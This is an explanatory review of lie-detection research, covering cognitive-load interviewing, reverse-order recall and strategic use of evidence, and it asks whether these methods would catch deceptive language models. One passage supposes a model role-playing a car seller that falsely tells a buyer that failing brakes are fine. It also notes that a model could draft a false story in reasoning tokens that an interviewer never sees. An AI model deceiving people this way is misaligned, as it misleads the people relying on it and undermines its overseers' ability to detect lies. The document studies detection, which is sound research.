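# Cognitive-load interviewing and whether machine deceivers share human processing limits

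## How interviews are used to detect lies

Cognitive-load interviewing is a way of detecting lies by making them harder to tell. An interviewer might ask a suspect to recount an evening backwards, on the theory that inventing the evening takes more attention than remembering it. Psychologists developed the theory by studying people, so the method may work only on liars with human mental limits. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now give deceptive answers too, and it is far from obvious that they lose track of a story under the same conditions as people do. Some other interviewing methods rely more on gaps in the liar's knowledge than on mental effort, and a machine may well have such gaps.

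### Why watching people fails

The oldest approach to lie detection is to look for signs of nervousness. *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and Porter, 2010) describes a Chinese test from about 1000 BC in which suspects had to chew rice powder and spit it out. Dry powder indicated a dry mouth, which was taken as a sign that the suspect was afraid and therefore lying, but honest people under suspicion get frightened too.

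Without equipment or training, people are poor at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements of just under a minute. Across the studies, people correctly classified an average of 54% of statements as lies or truths. Most of the studies used equal numbers of each, so random guessing would have averaged 50%.

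That average combines the judges' 61% accuracy on truths with their 47% accuracy on lies. Given 100 true statements and 100 lies, they would judge 108 of the 200 correctly, or 54%. People tend to believe what they are told. A judge who believed everybody would score 100% on truths, 0% on lies and 50% overall, so a researcher who reports catching more liars also needs to report how many honest people the method misjudged. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths, so those judges were mostly more suspicious rather than more skilled.

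The same judges' accusations would also be less reliable if lies were rare. If only 10 statements in 100 were lies, the judges would call about 40 of the 100 statements lies, and only about 5 of those accusations would be correct.

Fewer than one in seven of the groups that Bond and DePaulo examined averaged above 60%, and the best reached 73%. Two decades later, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) still use the 54% figure as the baseline in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*. They asked 246 people about 17 features of speech, ten of which earlier research had linked to truth or lying. As a group, the participants recognised two of the ten. Those with more accurate beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible, but they were no better at spotting lies.

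Better knowledge would help more if the cues were strong. Researchers measure a cue's strength with an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. Suppose honest accounts average 20 checkable details, false accounts average 18, and the standard deviation in both groups is 5. Then d is (20 − 18) / 5, or 0.4. If the counts in each group follow a bell curve, a judge who labels accounts with more than 19 details honest and the rest false will classify about 58% of them correctly.

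Most real cues are weaker than that. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a median d of 0.10 across 88 behaviours, which means that liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%. Drawing the line halfway between the groups would then give 52% accuracy. (Bond and DePaulo also report a d, of about 0.40, but theirs describes how well judges separate lies from truths relative to the variation among judges. It cannot be converted into accuracy in the same way.)

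Even 0.10 may be too high. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations of what the published literature would look like if journals slightly favoured positive findings. Under that assumption, the existing evidence is indistinguishable from what researchers would see if people could not detect lies from speech or behaviour at all.

### Do combined cues do better?

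Several weak cues might still be useful in combination. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) covers 144 samples of speakers for which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from two or more cues. Hartwig and Bond estimated that such formulas would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, a machine-learning classifier was 67% accurate, while unaided people were 46% accurate, which was not reliably different from chance.

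Hartwig and Bond warn against concluding from the gap between 68% and 54% that people waste the evidence in front of them. To fit a formula, a researcher needs many lies and truths told in similar situations and has to know which are which, whereas a detective has one suspect and doesn't know whether that person is lying. Their analysis does weaken the common complaint that laboratory lies are too trivial to teach anyone much. Lies told by highly motivated people, mostly in real criminal investigations, were about as predictable as lies told with nothing at stake.

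Formulas for detecting lies can also fail on new cases. *Cry me a river*, a 2012 study, examined televised appeals for the return of missing relatives, some made by people who had murdered the relative. Four cues together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language) identified the deceptive appeals with 90% accuracy. Ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tested the cues on new appeals in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*. Some of the cues appeared again, but overall they predicted deception no better than chance, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

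Verschuere and colleagues instead had interviewers rely on detail alone, rating each statement from 0 to 10 on how detailed it was and believing any that scored six or more. In a test with 44 speakers and four interviewers, the interviewers correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 79%. That accuracy is strikingly high, but the test was small. In two other experiments, people who judged detail alone did better than people who used several cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated those two experiments in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, and only one of the results held. Detail seems to help distinguish truths from lies, but it is less clear that ignoring other cues improves accuracy.

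### Changing the questions

Liars show few signs of lying on their own, but an interviewer can try to draw out more. *Outsmarting the Liars* says cognitive lie detection aims to ask questions that produce larger differences between liars and truth-tellers than passive observation can find. Vrij and colleagues explain that the field shifted its focus from emotion to thinking because nobody has found a question that makes liars nervous and leaves honest people calm, and they doubt that anyone will. They think a question that takes more mental work from a liar than from a truth-teller is a realistic goal.

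The argument depends on working memory, which a person uses to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds. Someone who reads a six-digit door code and repeats it silently on the way to the door is using working memory. If a neighbour stops them to ask for directions, they have to work out a route while remembering the code, and they may forget some of the digits. The question has increased their cognitive load, which is the demand that tasks make on working memory and attention. Working memory is separate from long-term memory, which stores things like memories of last year's holiday.

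A truthful witness can search long-term memory and report what is there. Brennen and Magnussen point out that a liar has to manage a story whose parts are poorly fixed in memory, and must keep every added detail consistent with the rest. In theory, adding cognitive load should hurt the liar more than the truthful witness.

Researchers usually group three families of technique under the cognitive approach:

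- **Imposing load** means making the interview itself more demanding, for example through reverse-order recall, in which a person recounts events from last to first.
- **Encouraging people to say more** gives truth-tellers room to add what they remember. Liars tend to hold back, because a longer false story is harder to control and offers more to check.
- **Asking unexpected questions** targets preparation. A suspect who has rehearsed "I went to the gym" may have no ready answer about exactly when, which someone who was there can try to recall.

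Unlike the other techniques, strategic use of evidence (SUE) requires independent information about the case. The interviewer lets the suspect give an account before revealing the evidence, then discloses it in planned steps and looks for conflicts.

These techniques exploit two different weaknesses. Reverse-order recall is a load-based method, meant to use up mental capacity that the liar needs. SUE is an information-based method, meant to exploit what the liar does not know. Even a suspect with a flawless memory and unlimited attention could contradict security footage that nobody had mentioned. Unexpected questions also count as information-based here because they exploit what the liar did not prepare, though inventing an answer on the spot surely takes effort too. Encouraging people to say more exploits both weaknesses.

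Most experiments on these methods use instructed lies, which people tell because the experimenter asked them to. In one study that Vrij and colleagues describe, the truth-tellers went to a shop and bought something, while the liars went to steal a wallet, and interviewers then questioned everyone about the visit. With this design, researchers know for certain who is lying, which is rarely possible in police work, but the liars have permission to lie and little to lose.

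### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each such run is called a forward pass. Each layer transforms the numbers that represent the text, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer ordinarily takes about 300 forward passes.

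The context window is the text a model can refer to while producing an answer. It holds the user's questions, any documents the user supplied and the model's earlier answers. In many current systems it can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. People often compare it to human working memory, which has a similar function but holds far less. A person under questioning has to remember what they said ten minutes ago, whereas the model's earlier answers stay in the window word for word as long as the conversation fits. The model may not make good use of everything in the window, however.

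Many models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. These reasoning tokens, also called chain of thought, enter the context window, so the model can build on them in later forward passes. An interviewer who reads only the final answer may never see them. In principle, a model could use them to draft a false story and check it against its previous answers before replying, whereas a human suspect has to do this mentally while the interviewer waits.

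Models also make many false statements that are not lies. Vrij and colleagues define deception in people as an attempt, successful or not, to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue, and they add that misremembering is not lying. A similar distinction separates a model's errors from its deceptive answers. A model makes an error if it gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty because its training left it with no reliable information about the date. But suppose a user gives a model a repair report on a used car with failing brakes, tells it to act as the seller, and asks about the brakes. If the model answers that they are in perfect order, its answer contradicts what the model represents as true.

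Researchers can investigate whether a false answer reflects deception or ignorance by asking the model the same question in a fresh conversation that gives it no reason to deceive. If it reliably answers correctly there, ignorance is a poor explanation for the earlier false answer. They can also look for traces of the right answer in the numbers inside the network. Neither check establishes that a model has intentions as a person does, but both help an interviewer interpret a contradiction. A model that gives two different years for a treaty may be lying, but more likely it never learned the date.

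## The view that lying takes more mental effort

Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, and colleagues have made the main case for load-based interviewing. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, they give six reasons why lying can take more mental effort than telling the truth. Suppose a man called in sick on Tuesday and went to the races, and his manager now asks about his day. First, he has to invent a plausible day in bed that fits anything the manager knows or might find out, and then remember what he told to whom. Second, he can't assume that people believe him, so he controls his own manner. Third, he watches the manager's face for signs of doubt. Fourth, he has to keep reminding himself to act ill. Fifth, he has to hold back the truth, which comes to mind as soon as somebody mentions Tuesday. Sixth, he has to call up the lie deliberately because it doesn't come to mind on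 its own.

In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) describe three mental functions that could account for the liar's extra work. Working memory keeps the truth available while the liar builds an alternative, response inhibition stops the truth from slipping out, and task switching lets the liar move between the honest and false parts of an account. A colleague who really did spend Tuesday in bed can say so without most of this work.

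People can do many demanding things smoothly, so the extra effort of lying doesn't by itself reveal a liar. The second half of Vrij's argument concerns the mental capacity a liar has left over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has 10 units of capacity, and that telling the truth in an interview takes 3 and lying takes 6. Both the truth-teller and the liar can get through an ordinary interview comfortably. If the interviewer adds a demand that takes 5 units, the truth-teller needs 8 and can still cope, but the liar needs 11, so some part of the liar's performance has to suffer.

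By the same arithmetic, the method could fail if the added demand is too small or too large. A demand of 2 units brings the liar to 8, still within capacity. A demand of 8 brings the truth-teller to 11 and the liar to 14, so both struggle and the interviewer may not be able to tell them apart. People also differ in capacity. A liar with 12 units can handle the 5-unit demand, while an honest person with only 7 cannot. An interviewer can't measure any of these quantities in a suspect, and has to hope that the demand is large enough to trouble liars but small enough to spare everyone else.

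### How interviewers add load

To use reverse-order recall, an interviewer only has to ask for it. A man who claims to have spent the evening at a restaurant would first describe arriving home, then paying the bill, and later the first course.

Vrij and colleagues give two reasons why recounting events backwards is taxing. People store events in the order they happened, so they have to reverse that order as they speak. Reversing the order also makes it harder to rebuild the story from a schema, a general script for how such occasions go (in a restaurant you sit down, order, eat and pay). A liar who never went to the restaurant presumably relies on that script more than someone who remembers the meal. The interviewer then looks for signs that the suspect is struggling, such as hesitation or sparse detail.

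Another way to add load is to give the suspect a secondary task to do while answering. Maldonado, Marchak and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Working Memory Capacity and Cognitive Load in Producing Lies*, used a pattern of dots. Participants first wrote truthful answers to 64 questions about themselves, such as the name of their first elementary school. Later they had four seconds to memorise the positions of four dots in a four-by-four grid. An experimenter then read out eight of the earlier questions, and the participant answered four honestly and lied in the other four, following a sheet marked "truth" or "lie" for each. Finally, the participant filled in the dots on a blank grid. The dots formed a straight line in the easy version and were scattered across the grid in the hard version, which made them harder to keep in mind while answering.

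Vrij's group has also asked people to hold the interviewer's gaze throughout. People tend to look away when they concentrate, because eye contact distracts them.

### Lies are slower

Some of the best evidence that lying takes effort comes from reaction times. In a typical experiment, a question such as "Is your name Twan?" appears on a screen. Participants press a key to answer as fast as they can, truthfully if the text is blue and with a lie if it is yellow. The researcher subtracts the average time for truths from the average time for lies and uses the difference as a measure of the extra effort lying takes.

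Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, that compared reaction times for lies and truths. People were slower when they lied, with an effect size d of 1.05 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That is about ten times the median of 0.10 for behaviours that people might watch for in a conversation. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of reaction times, because these experiments compare each person's lies with that person's own truths, usually over dozens of questions. A detective who asks a stranger one important question has no such baseline.

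Two older pooled analyses of interview studies found almost no difference in response time between lying and telling the truth (d = 0.02 and 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues attributed this to poor measurement. Researchers had taken few measurements from each person, had not told participants to hurry, and had often used stopwatches. The results may also mean that the delay is real but of little use in conversation. In the experiments it tends to be a fraction of a second, and a suspect who pauses to choose a word will hide it.

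The theory has support beyond reaction times. People report that lying feels harder, and brain scans show more activity during lying in regions that are also highly active during other complex tasks. No region has proved consistently more active when people tell the truth.

However, the effort that lying takes varies. Suchotzki and colleagues describe a theory that lying gets easier as the liar rehearses the false answer, and harder the more strongly the liar remembers the true one. They also pooled 17 smaller studies of people who used tricks to beat the test, such as slowing down their honest answers, and found that the method was vulnerable to them. Nearly all this evidence also concerns instructed lies. As *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* points out, the participants in the 114 studies did not choose to deceive anyone, and a person who does choose to may need extra effort or may have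 picked an easy lie.

### What added load has to achieve

Slower lies support the general theory that lying is effortful. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, separate that theory from the load hypothesis, which is a further prediction that researchers derive from it. The load hypothesis holds that extra load widens the difference between lies and truths. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction, and for reaction times the load interaction is:

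(lie − truth, under load) − (lie − truth, without load) > 0

Some invented reaction times show why the distinction matters. Suppose that without added load people take 800 milliseconds to tell the truth and 1,000 to lie, a gap of 200. Three things might happen when a researcher adds a secondary task.

| Invented example | Truth under load | Lie under load | Gap under load | Load interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
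| Load slows lies more | 850 ms | 1,150 ms | 300 ms | +100 ms |
| Load slows both equally | 1,000 ms | 1,200 ms | 200 ms | 0 ms |
| Load slows truths more | 1,000 ms | 1,100 ms | 100 ms | −100 ms |

In every row, lying is slower than telling the truth, and load makes lying harder. Only the first row supports the load hypothesis. In the second row, load slows everyone and gives the researcher no new information about who is lying.

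An interviewer who counts only the liars caught could easily mistake the second row for success. Suppose the interviewer treats any answer that takes longer than 900 milliseconds as a lie. Without load, the average truth takes 800 milliseconds and passes, while the average lie takes 1,000 and fails. Under load, the average lie takes 1,200 milliseconds, so the interviewer catches more liars, but the average truth now takes 1,000 and fails too.

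Even a positive interaction may help detection less than it seems, because the gap between truths and lies has to grow relative to the spread of individual answers. If load made every answer take 20% longer, truths would average 960 milliseconds and lies 1,200, and the gap would grow from 200 to 240. But the differences between individuals would also grow by 20%, so the two sets of answers would overlap exactly as much as before.

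### The 2008 experiments

The same logic applies whether researchers count signs of deceit or measure how often observers are right. *Increasing cognitive load to facilitate lie detection* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2008), the study that made reverse-order recall popular, used both measures. In the first experiment, 80 mock suspects lied or told the truth about a staged event, some of them recounting it in reverse order. The reverse-order interviews contained many more cues to deceit. In the second, 55 police officers watched a selection of the videos and judged who was lying.

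The officers correctly classified 42% of the lies in the ordinary interviews and 60% of those in the reverse-order interviews. Vrij and colleagues reported that reverse order did not bias the officers towards one verdict, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the improvement.

Part of that 18-point gain reflects a low baseline. Judges in the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled identified 47% of lies on average, so 42% is low even for an untrained audience, as Vrij and colleagues acknowledge. Measured against 47%, the gain is 13 points. That would still be valuable if it held up, although the officers missed four lies in ten. In a later experiment, observers also did better when interviewees had to maintain eye contact.

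### Does load widen the gap?

A decade after the police officers' experiment, Verschuere and colleagues pooled the 21 reaction-time studies they found that could test the load interaction directly, with 792 participants in total. Twelve studies used a secondary task, three had participants answer in a foreign language, and three had them do something tiring beforehand. The remaining studies used time pressure, stress or lack of sleep. Every study timed at least 20 lies and 20 truths from each participant.

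Without load, truths took an average of 1,019 milliseconds and lies 1,205. With load, truths took 1,054 and lies 1,201. The gap shrank from 186 milliseconds to 147, a load interaction of −39, because truths slowed down while lies hardly changed. The standardised effect was −0.18, which is small but statistically significant and in the opposite direction to what the load hypothesis predicts. Of the 21 studies, only two found that the gap widened significantly, eight found that it narrowed significantly, and 11 found no clear effect.

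Verschuere and colleagues offer an analogy, which they admit is speculative. A fast car normally arrives sooner than a slow one, but in a traffic jam both crawl. Telling the truth is normally fast because the answer comes to mind easily, but heavy load may remove that advantage. This corresponds to the 8-unit demand in the invented arithmetic above, which overwhelms both people.

Cognitive load might even help some liars. Verschuere and colleagues mention that a secondary task might distract a liar from the difficult interview, and note that mental arithmetic is an established way to beat a polygraph.

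The results varied widely, and Verschuere and colleagues attribute about 81% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. Load could therefore help under some conditions, but they found no type of load or lying task that produced a significant effect in the predicted direction. Foreign-language questions did the most harm. Unpublished studies were also less favourable to the load hypothesis (−0.34 on average) than published ones (−0.02), so the published studies alone give too favourable a picture.

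A defender of reverse-order recall can fairly object that pressing a key is very different from keeping up an alibi. None of the 21 studies asked participants to tell a story backwards, and a person who denies that their name is Twan has little to invent and no earlier statements to keep straight. But the key-press studies do make heavy demands on participants to suppress the truth, which is one part of Vrij's argument, and their results on that part do not support the load hypothesis.

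Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, used the dot pattern again but came a little closer to an interview by timing spoken answers. Participants gave one- or two-word answers to questions about themselves, such as "What is your dream car?" Half the answers were lies that they had to make up on the spot. In the first experiment, with 75 people, the gap between lies and truths was 353 milliseconds under high load and 181 under low load. This positive load interaction of 172 milliseconds looks at first like a success.

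The gap between lies and truths grew under high load mainly because truths got faster, which makes the result look like much weaker evidence that lying takes more mental effort. Average times for truths fell from 1,085 milliseconds under low load to 941 under high load, while lies barely changed, from 1,266 to 1,294. No theory predicts that remembering a harder pattern makes honest people answer faster. The second experiment had 155 people and tighter timing, since a computer revealed the questions instead of an experimenter reading them aloud. The gap was 436 milliseconds under high load and 455 under low load, and the interaction between lying and load disappeared.

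In *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load* (2026), Brennan and Hutchison then tested pairs of participants, one answering and the other judging. Cognitive load was unrelated to anything they measured. How well participants could control their attention was related to how quickly they lied, but not to whether their partners caught them.

The most encouraging result for the load hypothesis comes from the earlier dot experiments by Maldonado and colleagues, including Hutchison. They measured the speakers' working memory by asking them to recall letters in order after a series of sums or sentences. High load made lies by people with low working memory capacity easier for observers to detect, but did not affect people with high capacity. This is what we would expect if people with less spare capacity find it harder to lie under load, and it suggests that load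 can expose some liars.

The low-capacity participants also had more trouble remembering the truth under high load, and Maldonado and colleagues warn that testimony that changes in this way could lead to wrongful convictions. Cognitive-load interviewing would miss a practised liar with a good memory and cast suspicion on a forgetful witness.

### Reverse order on trial again

There were early signs that reverse-order recall could hurt honest people. Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015), in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, sent students on an errand to a library. Some planned to collect reference materials, and others planned to steal them and prepared a cover story. A confederate intercepted each student on the way, and an interviewer asked them to describe, in forward or reverse order, what they had planned to do over the next 15 minutes.

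Online observers correctly believed 47% of the honest students who spoke in forward order, but only 37% of those who spoke in reverse. The share of lies they identified rose from 36% to 40% with reverse order, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Fenn and colleagues found that honest students in the reverse-order interviews seemed to be thinking harder, which made them look more like liars. With 19 students divided among four conditions, a couple of unusually awkward speakers could have produced much of this effect. Fenn and colleagues also argue that describing a plan may be harder than describing a memory, which would leave an honest person with less spare capacity.

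A more direct test concerned lies about past events. In *Imposing cognitive load to elicit cues to deceit* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2012), 31 professionals described a route they took, once truthfully and once falsely, in both chronological and reverse order. The lies showed more signs of deceit when told backwards. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025) repeated that study in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?* Theirs was a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to the paper before anybody collects data. Such replications are unusual in this field. Meijer and Verschuere (2025), in *Editorial to special issue on direct replications in legal and criminological psychology*, searched the journal that published this replication and found only one other article, outside their special issue, with "replication" in its title.

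Brimbal and colleagues interviewed each participant twice about a mission. Participants lied in one interview and told the truth in the other, and in each they gave their account in both chronological and reverse order. Truthful accounts were more detailed and plausible than false ones. Reversing the order did not widen the difference, either on the original study's cues or on those that Brimbal and colleagues added. In a second experiment, new participants read transcripts or watched videos and judged who was lying. Order had some effect on their yes-or-no verdicts about truthful speakers, but none on overall accuracy. Brimbal and colleagues advise against training practitioners in the technique until the theory behind it is better developed.

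Their paper first appeared online in 2023, and Vrij and Leal (2023) published a reply. Vrij and Leal agreed that reverse-order recall is not much use for imposing load. Vrij had said so in print as early as 2016, partly because pooled detection accuracy for load-based methods was only about 60%. They also don't recommend asking people to maintain eye contact or memorise a car's number plate during the interview, because the differences between liars and truth-tellers were not particularly strong and, in their view, such instructions wouldn't be feasible outside a laboratory.

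Vrij and Leal still believe in the principle of imposing load, but they dispute some of the replication's methods. They argue that participants in the 2012 study were more motivated, and that an honest person who can't be bothered to give a full account will sound like a liar. This is plausible but untested. They also doubt that the online observers paid attention, but that can't explain the main failure, because the first experiment compared the accounts themselves and didn't depend on those observers. Vrij and Leal acknowledge that the effects in the original study were rather weak, which made a failed replication fairly likely from the start.

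In their view, the nearest thing to a success is interviewing two suspects together. The interviewer interrupts one suspect's answer and asks the other to continue it. Honest pairs continued the story fluently, while lying pairs waited longer and tended to repeat the partner's last words. Observers who watched for these signs were 76.7% accurate. However, load may not explain this result. The liars may have hesitated because they had never agreed on what happened next, which two people who really spent the evening together would both know.

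Vrij's group still uses reverse-order recall, but now to elicit more details. After a suspect has told the story once, the interviewer asks for it again in reverse, because recalling a real event in a different order can bring back details that the first telling missed. Liars add less, since they prefer to keep their stories simple. *Deception and Cognitive Load* notes that before lie-detection researchers adopted the technique, it was part of the cognitive interview, where it was used to help witnesses recall more details, not to increase load.

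Asking for an account in reverse order may help expose lies by overloading liars or by helping truth-tellers remember more. If it works by overloading people, it should fail against a liar with plenty of working memory. If it works by improving recall, the liar's mental capacity hardly matters, because there is no real memory of an invented event to retrieve. When a study finds that liars and truth-tellers differ more in reverse order, researchers still have to check whether the liars got worse or the truth-tellers got better to tell which explanation is right.

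### Which reason is under test?

In *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022), the psychologist David Neequaye traced how researchers in 24 publications got from the claim that lying is hard to the prediction that cognitive load exposes liars. The researchers drew on the same stock of justifications, but not systematically. Neequaye argues that this protects the load hypothesis from severe tests, meaning tests that it would probably fail if it were false. Critics don't know which justification to target, and the justifications are too ambiguous to show what result would count against them.

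*A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2023) examines seven of the justifications, including the claim that having to suppress the truth handicaps liars in a way interviewers can exploit. Neequaye concludes that they vary in quality and that nobody knows how sound each one is. An earlier version, *A Critical Review of Cognitive Load Lie detection*, found significant limitations in all seven.

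Suppressing a true answer may well take effort, but the load hypothesis also requires that the secondary task draw on the same mental resource and that the truth come to mind as readily as it does without the task. If Verschuere and colleagues are right that load makes true answers harder to retrieve, the liar may have less to suppress, and the hypothesis's prediction would then fail even if suppression takes effort.

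Vrij's other reasons also depend on the liar and the lie. The man who went to the races doesn't have to invent a day in bed if he can describe a real one from last winter and change the date. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* suggests that a liar who uses a real memory this way might find the story no harder to tell in reverse than an honest person would. It also asks whether practising the lie backwards would remove the signs that interviewers look for. As for watching one's own manner, Vrij and colleagues accept that honest people can be afraid of not being believed and may have to think hard about their answers.

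Because so many factors are involved, a researcher can explain away almost any disappointing result. The load may have been too light to have an effect, or heavy enough to strain liars and truth-tellers alike. The liars may have rehearsed, or the honest participants may not have been trying. Any of these explanations may be true of a particular study, and some have already appeared in this debate, but they are much more convincing when a researcher states them before collecting the data.

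Verschuere and colleagues suggest measuring participants' cognitive ability and checking that the load taxes them, which would allow a fairer test. A researcher could then set light, moderate and heavy loads for each person based on that ability, and predict in advance that the gap between lies and truths will widen under the moderate load and close under the heavy one. If the gap stayed the same at all three levels, the load hypothesis would have failed this test.

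## The view that liars are exposed by what they do not know

The judges in most lie-detection experiments know nothing about the case and have only a stranger's words and manner to go on. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg University, points out that in most police interviews, by contrast, there is some evidence, such as a witness report or a fingerprint. The suspect usually doesn't know what it is.

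This suggests that liars can also fail because they lack information. A guilty suspect has to decide which facts to admit without knowing which ones the interviewer can already prove. A liar faces a similar problem when asked about something he never experienced, such as the layout of a restaurant where he claims to have had lunch. More mental capacity might help him invent an answer, but he still wouldn't know the right one.

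### Holding back the evidence

Interviewers often give up this advantage by presenting their evidence at the start. Hartwig describes observations of American interrogations, which typically opened this way, as some police manuals recommend. A guilty suspect who hears that the police found his footprints at the scene knows not to claim that he has never been there. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a summary of the research for people who train interviewers, warns that revealing too much too early can help a liar sound convincing.

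In strategic use of evidence, the interviewer questions the suspect before revealing the evidence rather than after. In a theft much like the one Hartwig staged for her experiments, someone steals cash from a briefcase in a shop, and the police find a customer's fingerprints on the briefcase. The fingerprints alone don't prove much, because an innocent customer might have moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. The interviewer wants to know whether the customer will admit touching it before he learns that the police can prove he did.

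The interview starts with a free account. The interviewer asks the customer to describe his afternoon in his own words and doesn't mention any evidence. An innocent man may well mention the shop and perhaps the briefcase, while a thief will probably leave out the briefcase and may leave out the shop.

The interviewer then asks the thief specific questions that relate to the evidence without revealing it, such as whether he went into any shops, noticed any bags there, or picked up or moved anything. These questions rule out innocent explanations that he might otherwise give later. If he had heard about the fingerprints at the start, he could have said that he moved the briefcase out of his way. Once he has said that he never saw a briefcase, he can't use that explanation without contradicting himself.

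Only then does the interviewer disclose the evidence. In Hartwig's early experiments this happened all at once, at the end. Later versions reveal each piece in steps, using a grid called the Evidence Framing Matrix. One dimension is how strong the source of the evidence sounds, and the other is how precisely the interviewer describes what it shows. For the briefcase, the grid might look like this:

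| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak source** | "We have information that you were in the town centre." | "We have information that you touched a briefcase in the shop." |
| **Strong source** | "We have fingerprints that place you in the town centre." | "We found your fingerprints on the briefcase in the shop." |

The interviewer starts at the top left, passes through one of the other squares and finishes at the bottom right. At each step, a thief who sticks to his denial adds another statement-evidence inconsistency, a conflict between what he says and what the interviewer can show. If he changes his story to fit the evidence, he removes that conflict but contradicts what he said earlier, which is a within-statement inconsistency. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use*, note that fewer liars change their story,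 since they tend to stick to the original.

### Why the guilty deny and the innocent volunteer

Denial makes sense to a suspect who doesn't know what evidence the police have, even if it often looks foolish afterwards. Hartwig divides a guilty suspect's behaviour into avoidance and escape. During the free account, he can avoid the danger by staying vague. A direct question about the briefcase removes that option. Admitting he touched it may incriminate him, while denying it lets him escape completely if the police have nothing but loses him his credibility if they have his fingerprints. Guilty suspects in Hartwig's experiments tended to deny it. She acknowledges that she arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

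Innocent suspects tended to think they didn't need a strategy. Among the mock suspects Hartwig's group asked, 60.5% of liars had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 37.5% of truth-tellers. The truth-tellers' most common strategy was to describe what happened. About 83% of them thought the interviewer would believe them, and many gave reasons like "I was innocent and it was showing". Hartwig connects this confidence to two findings from social psychology: people overestimate how visible their inner states are to others, and they expect good things to happen to people who deserve them.

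Truth-tellers' confidence that they will be believed can be dangerous. When the interviewer had no training in the technique, 81% of truth-tellers expected to be believed, but only 57% were.

The technique also depends on innocent people being open, and some have reasons not to be. A man who was in the shop with a lover might deny going there, and a man with an old conviction for theft might keep quiet about the briefcase. Others will forget that they touched it. Students playing innocent suspects have nothing like this to hide and did their errand very recently, so experiments probably make innocent people look more forthcoming than they are in police work.

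### From 42% to 85%

Hartwig's first experiment on the method tested only the timing of evidence disclosure. Of 64 students, some stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others ran an errand there that required them to touch the briefcase. The witness reports and fingerprints therefore fit both the guilty and the innocent. Interrogators revealed this evidence at either the beginning or the end of the interrogation, and 128 other students watched the videos.

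Observers who watched the early-disclosure interviews judged 42% of suspects correctly, while those who watched the late-disclosure interviews judged 61% correctly. When suspects heard the evidence early, liars and truth-tellers mentioned it equally often and rarely contradicted it. When suspects heard it late, liars mentioned it less often than truth-tellers and contradicted it more often. Late-disclosure observers identified 68% of the lies but only 54% of the truths. Hartwig suggests that they treated a contradiction as a sign of lying but did not treat its absence as a sign of honesty.

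The next experiment, which Hartwig's group published in a journal in 2006, produced the best-known result in this area. Half of the 82 police trainees who took part first had a session of about three hours. They learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions around them and hold the facts back until the end, and they practised on each other. The session didn't cover body language or any other general sign of lying. Each trainee, trained or not, then read a short case file, interrogated one mock suspect in their own words and decided whether that person was lying.

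The trained group made 35 correct judgements out of 41 (85.4%), and the untrained group made 23 out of 41 (56.1%). Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference, because the trained group wrongly disbelieved three of 20 truth-tellers, while the untrained group disbelieved nine of 21. The trained group also missed fewer liars, three of 21 compared with nine of 20.

If only ten of 100 suspects were lying and these error rates held, trained interviewers would accuse about 22 people, about nine of them correctly. Untrained interviewers would accuse about 44, five or six of them correctly. Training would help a great deal, but most of the people whom trained interviewers accused would still be innocent.

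Liars contradicted the evidence more when the trainee questioning them had received the training, and only the trained group relied on contradictions to reach their verdicts. A detective who learned to hold back evidence but still judged people by their nervousness might gain much less.

The 85.4% figure is also imprecise. With 41 interviews, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%. Hartwig lists further limits: the suspects were students, the crime was simple, the case had few pieces of evidence, and nobody checked whether the skill lasted. Yet *Scientific Interrogation* (2025), an overview of the technique, still cites the figure as evidence that the technique works.

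### What later experiments add

Later research supports the claim about timing more clearly than the accuracy figure. In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and they did so more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than early.

The review found signs of small-study effects, in which smaller studies tend to report larger effects. This often happens when researchers publish small studies only if the results are striking, which makes the average exaggerate the true effect. The review recommends considerable caution about the size of some of its estimates. It also measures how often suspects contradicted the evidence, but interviewers still have to notice those contradictions and interpret them correctly.

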